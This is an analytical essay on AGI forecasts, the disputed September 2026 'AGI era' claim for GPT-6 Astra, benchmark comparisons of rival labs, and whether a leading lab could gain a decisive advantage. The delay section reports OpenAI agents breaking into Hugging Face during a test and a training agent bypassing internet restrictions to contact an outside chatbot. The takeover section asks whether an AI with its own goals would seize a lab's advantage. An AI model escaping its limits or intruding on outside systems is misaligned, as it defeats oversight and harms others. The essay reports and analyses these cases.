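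| Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | Personal estimate |
| Metaculus | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 | Median |
| FRI experts | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 | Median, if it arrives before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast twice. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the original scenario from April 2025, in which AI passed the human level in mid-2027 and became superintelligent by early 2028. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) explains that in December 2025 the group moved its typical dates to May 2031 for AI that automates coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. The following November it returned to 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, had previously given 2030 as his median for AI that can take over AI research.

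METR's report was the biggest reason for the latest change to the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. The project calculates that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that followed, so it was reasonable for him to change his forecast. But because the new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, it shouldn't count as independent confirmation of a fast timeline.

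The group thinks the main thing AI researchers still lack is "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. Anthropic's staff told METR something similar. According to McCandlish's summary of the report, AI couldn't yet, by itself, make the most important contributions to training a model.

Christiano gave three days of talks in November, after METR's report. Zvi reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants labs to pause until alignment and security are much better. He is the leading advocate of a gradual path, but he always thought gradual progress could become extremely fast. His forecast is about AI taking control from people, which need not happen at the same time as AGI.

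Zvi is more cautious, and puts the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. Assuming nobody slows down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to an automated AI researcher by the end of 2028.

### How much depends on definitions

The two Metaculus questions show how much the definition of AGI can affect a forecast. To meet the first definition, a system must pass several tests, including a conversation test and a video game. The requirements for the second include a robot that can assemble a model car. The median date for the second is more than four years later, although both medians come from forecasters on the same site. A lab could therefore announce AGI in 2028 under the first definition, and a forecaster who expected it in 2032 under the second could also be right.

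OpenAI and FRI also differ partly because they use different definitions. OpenAI's automated researcher would need to do one kind of work, whereas FRI's standard covers every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that could run a machine-learning laboratory might still be worse than good lawyers or diplomats at their jobs.

But different definitions can't fully explain the spread in forecasts. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. That comes close to FRI's standard for AGI, but the median forecast of FRI's experts is 2050. That median assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance, so they put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%. Hassabis's definition is stricter than either group's because it requires AI to invent new theories, yet he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029.

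Part of the remaining gap comes from timing, because FRI surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, well before METR's report. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also notes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If Naam is right, though, benchmarks make the experts look more wrong than they are.

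The rest is a disagreement about how far away AGI is and whether research will keep accelerating. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace and the pace doubles again every year. The amount of progress after $t$ years, measured in years at the old pace, is

$$\int_0^t 2\cdot 2^{s}\,ds=\frac{2(2^t-1)}{\ln 2}$$

The table shows how long it would take to reach AGI from different starting points.

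| Distance to AGI at the old pace | If the old pace returns | If the pace stays doubled | If it doubles again every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 years | 10 years | 5 years | 2.2 years |
| 20 years | 20 years | 10 years | 3.0 years |

Suppose one person thinks AGI is five years away at the old pace of research and another thinks it is 20. If the pace keeps doubling, their predicted dates should be only a year and a half apart, compared with 15 years if the old pace returns. The date therefore depends more on whether research keeps accelerating than on how far away AGI looks today. The evidence for another doubling is weak, since METR's report covers one lab and roughly one year of faster progress. Sceptics such as LeCun would also reject the table's premise that more progress of the current kind leads to AGI.

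### What could delay a lab

Limited computing power could slow a lab even if its AI kept getting better at research. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project forecast later dates than in its original scenario, partly because it allowed for power shortages, slow construction of data centres and a limited supply of chips. METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would seriously hold the company back in the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in this finding, because its view changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding from the public version.

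A safety problem can stop a lab more suddenly. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and most uses of them that involve operating tools, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

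OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Zvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That model was soon one of the two highest-scoring on the ECI. The frontier usually gains a little over two points in two months, so even if OpenAI lost the full two months, the delay was small compared with the spread in the forecasts. A delay of that length would still be enough for a rival less than two months behind to take the lead.

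A pause by one lab affects which lab reaches AGI first more than it affects when AGI arrives. If all the leading labs paused, AGI would be delayed by roughly the length of the pause, and possibly less if they kept buying chips and could train larger models afterwards. A lab that pauses also loses more progress as research speeds up. If the pace doubled, a six-month pause would lose as much progress as the lab used to make in a year.

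The labs have shown some interest in slowing down together. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR found that Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace in the weeks around his appeal, though some of the models METR studied were already in training by then.

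In late November OpenAI proposed measuring the pace of progress by the perplexity of newly trained models, which is how uncertain they are about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better. If the labs agreed to limit how fast perplexity fell, they would slow the part of training in which models learn to predict text, but they could still make large gains through reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1.

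## OpenAI's "AGI era" statement of September 2026 and what rivals did next

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, gave reporters his own opinion on whether the model was AGI. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as leaving it "up to the reader" to decide and then adding, "I think we're there." OpenAI did not formally declare that the model was AGI, and, according to Business Standard, its launch materials made no such claim.

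Brockman's other remarks were vaguer. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was officially declaring it, described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler, who thinks AGI has become a marketing term, predicted that every headline would use that line. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) used it in its headline, which left out Brockman's hedging.

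In April, Brockman had still spoken of AGI as something to come, telling Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI". In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to techtrenches.dev (2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was less cautious than either of them. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), he said after the launch that "AGI has arrived". His statement is weak evidence that Astra crossed a threshold, because he had already said in March that he thought AGI had effectively arrived, and because his company sells AI labs most of their chips.

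### The contract behind the word

Until April 2026, a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended the company's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, its biggest early backer. The companies' 2023 contract reportedly defined AGI as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit.

This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. On 27 April 2026 they changed the deal again so that the payments run through 2030 regardless of what OpenAI's technology can do.

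Brockman made his statement 129 days later. techtrenches.dev notes the sequence but says it doesn't prove a motive. The change may make his opinion slightly more credible, because OpenAI could no longer avoid the payments by declaring AGI. But it also meant Microsoft no longer had the same reason to demand proof, and Brockman could call Astra AGI without having to satisfy anyone.

### Comparing Astra with the definitions

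OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, comes fairly close to measuring this. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that the launch materials left GDPval out.

A high GDPval score would have been more relevant to the Charter than the mathematics and hacking scores OpenAI published, but it would not have settled the question, because the test consists of single tasks and most jobs involve months of connected work. According to Zvi, the charts OpenAI released with GPT-6.2 Astra in November appear to include an internal second version of GDPval.

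Some of the September results concern ordinary work. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows, the score rose from 13.3% to 41.4%. These are big improvements, but a model that scores 41% on such a test probably still needs a person to check much of its work.

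Constantin gives a second OpenAI definition of AGI, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". This definition is easier to claim to have met than the Charter's because it doesn't mention work or autonomy. AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified any definition, test or standard of evidence.

The society therefore checked Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. For Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also listed Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Astra has no body, so it can't take that test by itself, though most definitions of AGI wouldn't require it to. The society concluded that there was no generally accepted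 test for AGI and that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the abilities researchers consider important.

It also warns against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, which came from OpenAI's stronger internal model. A lab's systems might together do everything a definition of AGI requires, even if no single system does.

ARC Prize was just as careful about Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, which Astra achieved with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize said that saturating the test does not prove AGI because the test's environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

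Astra had a small lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index and tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index. Neither result suggested that OpenAI had built a different kind of system from everyone else's.

### From September to November

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 19 days after Astra. By the end of the month it had overtaken Astra, which had been first on Artificial Analysis's index. Opus 5.5 can hardly have been a response to Brockman, since it must have been nearly finished when he spoke.

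The three largest American labs all released new models over the next two months. By late November the main contenders were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5 of its index by then, so its November scores can't be compared with those from September. The table shows each company's best result on that index and on two other kinds of test.

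| Late November 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5 | 62 | 65 | 60 |
| GDPx, difficult professional tasks | 19.3% | 16.4% | 10.9% |
| Arena, text | Not in the top ten | 1507 | 1527 |
| Arena, web front-ends | 1764 | 1822 | 1769 |
| Arena, agents | 14.6% | 27.4% | 18.3% |

Each company leads at least one row. Anthropic leads the Artificial Analysis index only when Fable 5.2 runs at maximum effort. According to Zvi, Fable 5.2 scores 62 at the next setting down, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra, and the two models are tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

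GDPx is an unusually hard benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. When SemiAnalysis, a company that researches the chip and AI industries, released it on 1 November, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 12%. Less than four weeks later GPT-6.2 Astra had 19.3%, as Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Google's best model still scored lower than Opus 5.5, which was by then two months old.

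OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on GDPx equals about six tasks if every task counts the same, so a different selection of tasks could have reversed it. Much of it may come from a single field. On the alignment tasks, some of which test whether a model asks permission before acting and protects personal data, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. If the 11 fields counted equally, that difference would account for

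$$\frac{37.6-9.3}{11}\approx 2.6$$

of the 2.9 points between them. Safety filters also lower both companies' scores by blocking some tasks in alignment, biology and cybersecurity. But OpenAI also comes first on a second version of the ranking, which leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance.

Arena measures what people like. Users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and Arena turns the votes into ratings. On the standard formula for such ratings, the chance that a voter prefers model $A$ to model $B$ is

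$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. For the week of 23 to 29 November, IT之家 (2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon in first place for text with 1527 and Claude Fable 5.2 in eighth with 1502. Those 25 points mean that voters would choose Carbon about 54% of the time. The front-end ranking covers the parts of a website that users see. There Fable 5.2 is 58 points above GPT-6 Astra, which gives it about 58% of the votes.

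The text ranking is a poor guide to difficult work. It puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a point above Fable 5.2, which is much stronger on harder tests. Kan and colleagues think most people who praise or criticise models online don't have problems hard enough to show the difference.

People who tried GPT-6.2 Astra on their own work were often disappointed. Every, a media and software company, gave it to a team of 30, and nobody who tried it switched to it. Zvi describes the model as very intelligent but bad at working out what the user wants. He also quotes people who were delighted with it for difficult mathematics, including one who finished a project with it after two months of work with Opus 5.5. The model is slightly below the original Astra on Arena's front-end and agent rankings, but the difference is within the margin of error.

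Competition also showed in the prices. IT之家 lists both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Their November successors both cost $8 and $40. A company whose model had made its rivals obsolete would have had little reason to charge less for the next one. Gemini 4 Carbon costs $2 and $10, a quarter of the November models' prices.

### Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

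On 20 November, 73 days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. NDTV reports that Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, responded that superintelligence had arrived, which prompted Yann LeCun's reply about self-driving cars. Anthropic itself made no such claim, and it declined to comment for Eisenstadt and Metz's article *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*.

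Mathematicians have verified the proof, meaning they have strong evidence that it contains no error. Few if any could have checked its 17 million lines by reading them. Lean checks each step, so the remaining risks were that the code proved the wrong theorem or that the checking software had a flaw.

The code might, for example, have contained a subtly easier statement under the name "Riemann hypothesis". The verifiers ruled this out by using a formal statement from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described that statement in a journal 16 months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have written it to suit his proof. Two independent tools then confirmed that his final theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly.

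To guard against flaws in the software, the verifiers exported the proof as plain data and ran it through several checkers written in different programming languages. The export kept any malicious code in the original files from interfering with the checks. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument, assuming standard set theory is sound. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that dozens of people compiled the code successfully.

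Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his own record of the checks. All 175,187 parts of the proof compiled, and its five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The checked result also includes the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, though not for all L-functions.

Understanding the proof will take much longer. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard points out that no human fully understands it yet, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. The prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that these rules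 came from "a pre-AI era". The same article says that Alpöge apologised for a joke about the proof's 250,000 pages, so that widely repeated figure may not be reliable.

The proof surprised even people close to the subject. In August, Anthropic had announced that Claude had improved an older result related to the Riemann hypothesis, but it didn't expect the same methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge then worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks. Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the hypothesis, told AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find such a proof, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. In the same article, another mathematician, Nestor Guillen, says the collaboration showed AI working "more like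 a tool".

The two proofs show that both companies had unreleased models capable of extraordinary mathematics that autumn, but not which model was better. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that OpenAI spent $15 million on Navier–Stokes. Without a similar figure for the Riemann proof, nobody can tell how much of either result came from the model and how much from computing power. Claude also had Alpöge's guidance. Mathematicians are more confident in the Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, but that reflects how thoroughly they have checked it.

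### What one case can settle

Competitors' models do not always become obsolete when a lab's leader says the lab has reached AGI, as the three months after Brockman's statement showed. A company that replaced Claude with Astra on 3 September would have had a reason to reconsider before the end of the month.

The same three months are a poor measure of OpenAI's lead. Its strongest model in September was the internal one behind the Navier–Stokes proof, and outsiders couldn't use or rank it. OpenAI also paused some training that autumn and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. Rivals might have needed longer to catch up if OpenAI had been releasing everything it could.

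The implications of this case for AGI depend on how AGI is defined. If generality is enough, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas believes, AGI arrived years before Astra and several companies already had it. If AGI must match every human cognitive ability, as Demis Hassabis requires, nobody has yet seen how quickly rivals can follow the first lab to build it. Astra also needed people to direct its research, so its short lead is little evidence of how long a system that could do AI research without them would stay ahead.

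## What a future AGI announcement would tell us about rival models

An AGI announcement is evidence that a lab is far ahead, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often labs without a large lead would announce AGI too. The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose a leading lab has a 5% chance of being more than two years of normal progress ahead of its rivals. A lab with that lead would announce AGI with probability 0.9, and a lab without it would do so with probability 0.3, perhaps because it uses a loose definition or wants investors' attention. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an announcing lab really is that far ahead:

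$$\frac{0.05\times 0.9}{0.05\times 0.9+0.95\times 0.3}\approx 0.14$$

Out of 1,000 such labs, 50 would have a huge lead, and 45 of those would announce AGI. But 285 of the other 950 would also announce it, so only 45 of the 330 announcements would come from a lab with a huge lead.

Suppose an independent tester finds that the new model is more than a year ahead of the trend. The chance of this result is 0.9 if the lab is far ahead and 0.05 if it isn't. About 41 of the 45 labs that are far ahead would get this result, compared with about 14 of the other 285, so the probability that the lab is far ahead rises to 74%.

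| Evidence | Chance that the lab is more than two years ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Announcement | 14% |
| Announcement, and the test shows a jump | 74% |
| Announcement, and the test shows no jump | 1.6% |

Passing the test is stronger evidence of a real lead than announcing AGI, because it is much harder to do without one. A lab that is far ahead is three times as likely as another lab to announce AGI, but 18 times as likely to pass the test by showing the jump.

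An announcement would be stronger evidence if a false one carried serious consequences for the lab. If only 5% of labs without a large lead would take that risk, the announcement alone would raise the probability that the lab has a large lead to 49%. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. An AGI claim in a filing to investors would therefore be stronger evidence than an executive's personal opinion at a launch, like Greg Brockman's in September 2026.

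The calculation also assumes that the test result didn't cause the announcement. But labs may announce AGI because they did well on some test, and a few will have done well by luck. If 30% of announcing labs without a large lead could show the jump, the final probability would be 32% instead of 74%, so a test that the lab didn't choose is much better evidence.

### Telling a real lead from a label

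If the announcement defines AGI, readers can check whether rival models also meet the definition. A definition based on generality might already cover several competitors. If the lab instead says that its system can do a skilled person's job for months without help, and no rival's model can, the lab has a real lead whether or not the system is called AGI.

The harness can also make a model appear to be ahead, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. Testers should run all the models in the same neutral harness, then run each model in the best harness available for it. A gap that appears only in the second comparison may come from harness software that a rival could copy quickly.

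Cost per task shows whether a lab has a better model or has simply paid for more attempts. Suppose a model solves 30% of problems in one try and a computer can recognise a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

$$1-0.7^{10}\approx 0.97$$

A rival with an equally good model could match that score by spending ten times as much. Separate attempts help less in practice, because a model often repeats its mistakes.

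It also matters who ran the tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two labs nearly agreed to test each other's models, but the deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage. Evaluators can also work inside a lab. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has started working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. These evaluators can examine unreleased models, but comparing them with rivals' models would require similar access at every leading lab.

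A lab can also choose which results to publish. If two equally good models take 20 tests, each should win about ten, so a launch page that lists eight wins and leaves out the losses doesn't show that the lab's model is better. Leads on many tests that someone outside the lab selected, especially private tests, are stronger evidence.

The most important question for the year after an AGI announcement is whether the new system speeds up the lab's own research. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which might help outsiders judge this. It discloses the logarithm of the perplexity of OpenAI's models, which measures how well they predict text before later training teaches them to reason or use tools. OpenAI wants the labs to share this measure.

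The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics after the company upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

A lab that announced AGI could publish this curve. A sudden drop would suggest a lead that wasn't yet visible in its products, but it wouldn't prove that AI had caused the drop. OpenAI's curve steepened in 2026, and the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

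Nobody can use perplexity to rank labs yet. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code, and other labs haven't published comparable figures, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes. Labs also split text into pieces differently and train on different data. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one of several measures.

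### What each view predicts

The four main views about AGI make different predictions about rivals.

| View | Rivals on the day | Rivals a year later | What rivals would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual path | A few months behind | Past the announced system, though perhaps still behind the newest one | Release their next models and cut prices |
| Sudden leap | Years behind | Still far behind if the method stays secret, close if it leaks | Drop their plans and look for the missing idea |
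| Rapid acceleration | A few months behind | A few months behind in time, but possibly years in capability | Put their own models and chips to work on research |
| AGI is distant or has no threshold | Wherever test results put them | Wherever ordinary competition puts them | Dispute the label and keep selling |

The prediction for a gradual path matches the leads Amodei sees today. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in November that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

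A good test could confirm or rule out a sudden leap within days of the announcement, but it couldn't distinguish gradual progress from the start of rapid acceleration, since the two could look much the same at first. Telling them apart would take repeated tests over the next few months, to see whether the gap with rival models was growing.

Even then, a modest acceleration would be easy to miss. If the leader's research doubled in pace, its three-month lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index would grow by less than four points, which is close to the margin of error. At ten times the old pace, the lead would reach nearly 40 points, which would be obvious.

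Rivals' public reactions wouldn't help much. After Levent Alpöge announced he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and called the result the beginning of a significant change, A News reports. Praise from a competitor is usually more convincing than praise from the lab itself, but Wang runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, so he also benefits if people believe superintelligence is near.

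### What a lead is worth

An announcement would help rivals by showing them that AGI was possible. DeepSeek matched some of o1-preview's results within about four months of seeing that long reasoning worked. If a lab announced AGI but didn't release the system, rivals would learn less, because they couldn't study the system's answers or train on them.

The lab could also turn its lead into money. Axios reports that Anthropic reached $30 billion in annualised revenue eight months before its end-of-2026 target, after its coding tool went viral. By then OpenAI's Codex had quickly caught up with that tool. In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That money could buy enough chips to maintain a lead after competitors had learned how the model worked, but Google also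 has large cash reserves.

Customers also have reasons to keep several suppliers in business. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant lab would be more worrying than not knowing which lab would win, since government buyers need to compare prices and meet compliance rules. Amazon invested early in Anthropic and also sells access to OpenAI's models. If rivals catch up within months, customers may get much of the benefit of a lead through lower prices, as they did that autumn.

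A lab can also give up part of its lead on purpose. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original date and can't check the delay. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

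### Decisive strategic advantage

In the most extreme case, the first lab to build AGI would gain so much power that its rivals no longer matter. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources that is large enough to let one project take control of the world.

Bostrom compares the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts two weeks and the closest rival is three months behind, the leader finishes its takeoff before the rival starts one. If the takeoff lasts 30 years, a three-month head start hardly matters. If it lasts months or a few years, the rival may or may not start its own takeoff before the leader finishes.

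Astral Codex Ten draws the same contrast. In a fast takeoff, whoever has the first such AI has complete control over what happens next, while in a slow one nobody is really in charge and the result depends on the usual political and economic competition.

A lead of a few months could be decisive only if several conditions held. Progress would have to be fast enough for those months to produce an enormous difference in capability, and the leader would have to keep rivals from stealing or rediscovering its methods. The AI would also need a quick way to turn intelligence into power, such as hacking, because building factories and weapons takes time. Finally, governments would have to refrain from stepping in.

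Rivals' combined resources are a strong objection. Suppose the leader has 20% of the world's AI computing power, and its software is $s$ times as efficient as everyone else's. It can do more AI work than all its rivals together only if

$$0.2\,s>0.8$$

which means $s$ must be above 4. A 90-day lead can eventually produce a much larger advantage than that if research keeps accelerating, but in the earlier illustration the leader's software was only 1.9 times as efficient after 90 days. Rivals would have time to respond, and slightly weaker AI systems could help them defend themselves. The comparison ignores differences in quality, though. If the leader's AI could do things that no number of weaker systems could, the total amount of computing power would matter less.

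Another objection is that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and didn't take control of the world. Bostrom accepts that a group of people with a decisive advantage might not use it, because people fear risks and have to coordinate with each other. An AI with its own goals might not hesitate in the same way. In that case the advantage would belong to the AI, and the lab would be in the same position as its rivals.

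The labs say they don't want one company to dominate. OpenAI supports "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. These are statements of intent, and a lab with a decisive advantage could ignore them.

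One of Amodei's proposed rules might limit how much a lead can grow. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier-advancing model to improve future models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a law that makes the wait 60 to 90 days.

If labs had to wait before using new models for research, the effect on rivals would depend on which models the rule covered. If the wait were 90 days and it applied only to models that set a new record, a follower 90 days behind the leader could start using its equally good model for research on the day the leader's wait ended, erasing the leader's head start in research. If the rule covered every model at that level, the follower would still be 90 days behind, but both labs would improve more slowly. Labs in countries without the rule could catch up in either case.

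### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The outcome could be very different if OpenAI keeps the promise in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first, and to assist it instead. OpenAI says it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI's promise would apply before anyone announced AGI, and it could affect rival models more than the announcement would. If OpenAI kept it, ChatGPT's models might stop improving, and the other lab might gain OpenAI's researchers and chips. OpenAI's models could then become obsolete through the company's own choice.

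It isn't clear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by this promise. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, lists five newer principles and doesn't repeat it. OpenAI (2026) said in a June policy document that these five principles guide its work. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That may go too far, because Altman doesn't withdraw the Charter, and he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before continuing. But working together on safety is a much weaker commitment than giving up the race.

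OpenAI has not explained in these documents how the promise would apply now. Some forecasters already think at least one lab has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, so another lab might meet the typical trigger under some definitions of AGI. But the Charter doesn't specify who would judge whether that lab was safety-conscious, or what happens if OpenAI is equally close. If Brockman is right that OpenAI already has AGI, the promise no longer matters, because no other lab can get close to AGI before OpenAI builds it.

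OpenAI would also face legal obstacles, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing not to compete. Even cooperation on safety raised antitrust concerns in September 2026, when OpenAI revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that Amodei had asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation.

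### A lab that says nothing

A lab could also build AGI and keep it secret. It might fear that rivals would copy the system or that the government would intervene, or it might consider the system too dangerous to release.

A lab with a huge lead might prefer secrecy, which would change what an announcement means. In the example at the start of this section, such a lab would announce AGI 90% of the time. Suppose it would do so only 10% of the time, while other labs still made announcements 30% of the time. An announcement would then lower the chance of a huge lead from 5% to 1.7%, and silence would raise it to 6.3%.

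Leading labs already keep their strongest models private. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who know about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything the public can use, though none yet far surpasses people in virtually every field. Many employees no longer think these models can be released safely, and some people at the companies want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

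Outsiders might still notice a secret AGI. The lab might publish discoveries that no public model could reproduce, as both companies did in mathematics that autumn, or suddenly start releasing better products much more often. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment whenever a lab starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Regulators could then learn about a system the lab never planned to sell, though competitors and customers might not.

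For most customers, rival models would remain as useful as before, because they couldn't buy the secret system. But the system could still affect companies that rely on rival models. Mills describes a proposal for labs to keep their best models to themselves and offer products in fields such as science and mathematics. A lab with AGI could sell drug designs or finished software, for example, and a company that used a competitor's public model to make the same things might lose its business without knowing the cause.

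Secrecy alone doesn't preserve a lead. In an October 2026 post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Claude Mythos from February to June. Competitors kept improving while the model stayed private. A lab that hid AGI for a year could find its rivals had nearly caught up, unless it had spent that year using the system to build something better.
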